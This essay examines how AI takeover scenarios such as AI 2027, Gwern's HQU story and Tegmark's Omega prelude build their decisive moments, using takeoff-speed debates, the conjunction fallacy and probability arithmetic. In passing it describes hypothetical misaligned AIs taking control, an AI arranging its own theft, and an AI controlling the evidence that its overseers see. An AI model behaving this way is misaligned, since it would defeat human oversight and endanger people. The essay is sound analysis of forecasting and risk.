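Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that progress would probably be continuous. People can usually make a slightly worse version of something before they can make the thing itself, so someone would probably build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already bring nearly the same economic growth and military power. By the time the full version arrived, the world would have changed, and its owners would face rivals with systems almost as good.

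The disagreement is largely about what "slightly worse" means. An aeroplane with nine-tenths of the lift it needs stays on the ground, but a programmer with nine-tenths of a colleague's skill is still worth hiring. Language models have so far been more like the programmer, since OpenAI was already earning billions of dollars in 2025 from models well short of AGI. This supports Christiano, although it doesn't rule out a missing idea that would produce a jump later. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but still considered the question open. Its *Will AI see sudden progress?* describes a takeover without any sudden step as possible but less likely.

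Continuous progress can still be very fast, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* sets out to distinguish continuity from speed. According to *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?*, Christiano expected the world economy to double in shorter and shorter periods. If the doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, the economy would grow 32-fold in 31 years along a smooth curve, but it would quadruple in the last three. People living through those years might well feel that everything had happened at once.

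Two of Ben Garfinkel's terms, explained on the wiki page *Sudden emergence*, help to separate the plots. A sudden emergence is a jump from fairly unimportant systems to AGI, while an explosive aftermath is a rapid rise from AGI onwards. Gwern's story has both, while AI 2027 has only the explosive aftermath. In Tegmark's prelude, Prometheus is already nearly as good at programming AI as its makers, the Omegas, when they start it, so for them the weekend is mostly aftermath. For everyone else it is a sudden emergence, because the Omegas have hidden all the earlier versions.

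The authors' beliefs therefore explain some of the differences between plots. Christiano argued for continuous progress in 2018, and his 2019 story has no decisive moment. The AI 2027 team expected a rapid but continuous intelligence explosion, and their story depicts one. But their forecast of fast progress doesn't imply the close vote that takes place in October in the story.

There is less evidence that Gwern and Tegmark believed in their decisive moments, because neither offered his story as a prediction. Gwern introduces *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* as a story that "may help stretch your imagination" about a hard takeoff caused only by known kinds of effects. He was showing only that such a takeoff could happen. Tegmark ends his Nautilus text by asking readers whether anything remotely like the Omega story could occur.

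### What a single storyline requires

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. Then they threw the story away and began again, many times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, which is some evidence that they didn't choose a climax first and arrange the plot to reach it.

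Their method still required one answer at each step. Lifland pointed out that choosing the most likely event every time would have produced a strangely uneventful story. If an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 per cent. A realistic story needs some unlikely events, and the writer has to decide which ones to include and when. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few.

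They also had to choose a year. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was 2027 only when the writing began. Lifland gave these medians:

| | When writing began, early 2024 | At publication, April 2025 | At the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030s | About 2031 | 2035, perhaps 2034 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved earlier again by the time the interview was published. Even so, 2027 was never Lifland's median, and by April 2025 it was no longer Kokotajlo's. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because it "would be annoying to change".

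The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be well before the median year. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it hasn't arrived yet, the same chance in each later year. The chance that it arrives in 2028 is then 9 per cent, because it may have already arrived in 2027, and the chance falls each year after that. So 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2033.

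Choosing an early year also made the plot more sudden. Lifland thinks early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. If AI can automate coding with less computing power and research than expected, the later stages will probably need less too. The scenario takes about one year to go from automated coding to superintelligence, while his median was two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. He found slower takeoffs plausible but sometimes harder to analyse, and less urgent because people would have time to respond. Writers who think this way will produce more stories with short decisive periods than their own probabilities justify.

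A long scenario is hard to change once its plot is set. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began AI 2027, so they gave the story one leading company, OpenBrain. They later came to expect a closer race but kept OpenBrain's lead, because changing it would have affected everything that followed. As a result, one committee has more power in the story than the team would have predicted when they published it.

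A believable plot also needs people with reasons to act. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, borrows two conditions from research on automated storytelling: characters must act to pursue their goals, and events must be causally connected to the rest of the story. In its example, a cartel that imposes an embargo must be able to do so, and the embargo must begin a plan that leaves the cartel better off. A committee facing a vote meets such conditions easily, because its members fear Agent-4 or want to beat China. The slow decline Kasirzadeh describes has many causes, but no one wants the outcome, so it is harder to turn into scenes.

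Writers can tell a takeover story without a decisive scene, as Christiano and Critch did, though they gave up most of the characters and dates that make AI 2027 easy to follow. AI 2027 also has no scene in which Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain. The story form can explain why some turning points happen in a room with people in it, but not why others are gradual.

### A choice that readers can see

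Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in their foreword that they hoped to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". A committee vote suits that aim better than months of badly designed training, because readers can picture themselves trying to influence a committee.

The team added the fork only after finishing the race ending. Lifland said they wanted to find out what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. He said they also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and wanted to appeal to a wider range of people. The fork was therefore meant partly to help the team think and partly to communicate with readers.

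There is a good practical case for building a forecast around a decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, points out that officials who know an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still know little about whether they could change it. The report recommends asking how the outcome would differ under different policies, and planning for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging without waiting for agreement on their probability. AI 2027 makes this kind of comparison with its two endings. But it gives only one story for each decision, so readers can't tell how much the vote changes the odds.

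Some readers also felt unable to act despite the fork. In a question session on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter wrote that most people they knew who had taken AI 2027 seriously had reacted with "hopeless, inert despair". Someone replying on the team's behalf pointed to the slowdown ending and promised recommendations for governments and companies. Another reader asked whether international political action could stop the race instead of a decision inside the leading company. The vote gives readers an example of where action could matter, but only ten people can take part in it.

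Tegmark invites readers to act without giving them such a scene. In the prelude, nobody outside the Omegas' company has a clear chance to stop them. Afterward, he asks readers what they want AI to do to jobs, laws and weapons, and "how would you write the ending?" Gwern said he wanted to make the machine learning of 2022 look unfamiliar. A story in which a routine experiment ends the world does this whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

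Of the three explanations, purpose best accounts for the close vote in AI 2027. Its authors expected a dangerous period and thought the "race" ending was more likely, but they wrote a vote that two people could have reversed by switching sides.

### Why more detail makes a story less likely

Lifland described a trade-off between detail and plausibility. A vague claim is more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific ideas to examine and dispute, even when each one is unlikely.

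The probability of a story falls quickly as the number of events it requires grows. If a story needs ten events, and each has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With twenty such events it is about 12 per cent, and with ten events at 80 per cent each it is about 11 per cent.

*What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) states the general rule that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, whether or not they are related. If they are closely related, adding the second lowers the probability by less. If a leaked memo made a vote certain, adding the vote to a story that already included the memo would not lower the story's probability.

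People often judge a more detailed description to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on this mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy. In the best known, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate whose description suggests an interest in social causes, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability* (2014) reports that 85 per cent of people chose the second answer when they saw the two options together. Their probability rankings almost exactly matched how well each option fitted the stereotype, with a correlation of 0.98.

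Training doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports it among experts and people with statistical knowledge as well as students and children. The review also mentions another explanation, that some people understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters. Someone who takes "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist has misread the question but hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

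The 85 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how many readers AI 2027 misleads, because a short puzzle about Linda is very different from a 15,000-word scenario. But the risk is similar. Someone who doubts that AI will take over by 2030 may find it easier to believe after reading a version with a theft, a leaked memo and a vote, even though that version requires all those events as well as the takeover. The motives and causal links that make the story convincing are also extra conditions that have to be true. Lifland said the team chose a scenario partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

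### When many paths lead to the same ending

The best reply to this problem is that the exact story doesn't have to happen. Suppose AI could take over in twenty independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Any one story would probably be wrong in its details, but its warning of a takeover could still be right.

The calculation changes if all twenty paths share a step. Suppose none of them can happen unless companies build very capable AIs with the wrong goals, which has a 20 per cent chance. Each path's overall chance is still 5 per cent if it has a 25 per cent chance once such AIs exist (0.2 × 0.25). If they do exist, the chance that at least one path follows is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7 per cent. But the overall chance of a takeover is 0.2 × 0.997, or about 20 per cent, and adding a hundred more paths through the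 same step would hardly change it.

Lifland used the many-paths reply for the race ending. He called the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs were running everything and everyone deferred to them, so the biological weapon was just one possible method. This is convincing about who ends up in control but less so about extinction, since Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at below 50 per cent, and thought many of his co-authors had been close to 50 when they wrote the scenario. The reply also doesn't show that misaligned AIs will reach that position, because every version of the race ending depends on that step.

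If twenty different paths lead to a takeover, a vote that occurs in only one of them has little effect on the total chance. So the more successfully an author defends an ending by pointing to the many paths that lead to it, the less any particular scene matters as a forecast. The exception is a step that all the paths share. In the second calculation, preventing that step would prevent nearly every takeover, so anyone who could prevent it would have a decisive choice, even if no single story made it look dramatic.

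### Changing the moment to see what it does

Changing the timing of a decisive moment can show whether the plot depends on that timing. If HQU woke at three in the afternoon with the researcher at his desk, he would still see only a small bump on a graph, so the hour mostly adds atmosphere. If the committee in AI 2027 voted in January 2028 instead of October 2027, Agent-5 would already control the evidence the committee sees, so the date is essential. The Omegas' jump could probably take six months instead of a weekend without changing the ending, as long as every rival was at least six months behind, because its speed matters mainly relative to their lead.

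Another test is to divide the choice among several companies. Suppose three companies had systems like Agent-4, each had an even chance of slowing down, and a slowdown worked only if all three agreed. If they decided independently, the chance of a successful slowdown would fall from one in two to one in eight. Lifland expected several evenly matched companies to race harder, but also to keep one another from gaining too much power.

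He also mentioned a scenario with several competing AIs by Steven Veld, a researcher who worked with the team. In it, China appears to steal one of the AIs, but that AI has arranged the theft itself. AI 2027 has a similar turning point, but there China's leaders decide to steal Agent-2. Better security against spies might prevent the theft in AI 2027, but in Veld's story the company would also have to guard against its own AI.

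The hardest test of a decisive moment is to write the story without it. If nobody calls a vote in AI 2027, the race ending follows anyway. In Gwern's story, HQU would finish its tasks with a good score and the researcher would report his error bars. The writer would then have to decide what happens in all the other runs that companies start that year. Suppose each run had a one in 10,000 chance of producing something like HQU, and companies made 10,000 runs a year. The chance of at least one such system would be about 63 per cent in the first year and over 99 per cent within five. The lucky run in the story would then have brought the danger forward by only a year or two. If companies made only ten runs a year, that luck would account for nearly all of the danger.
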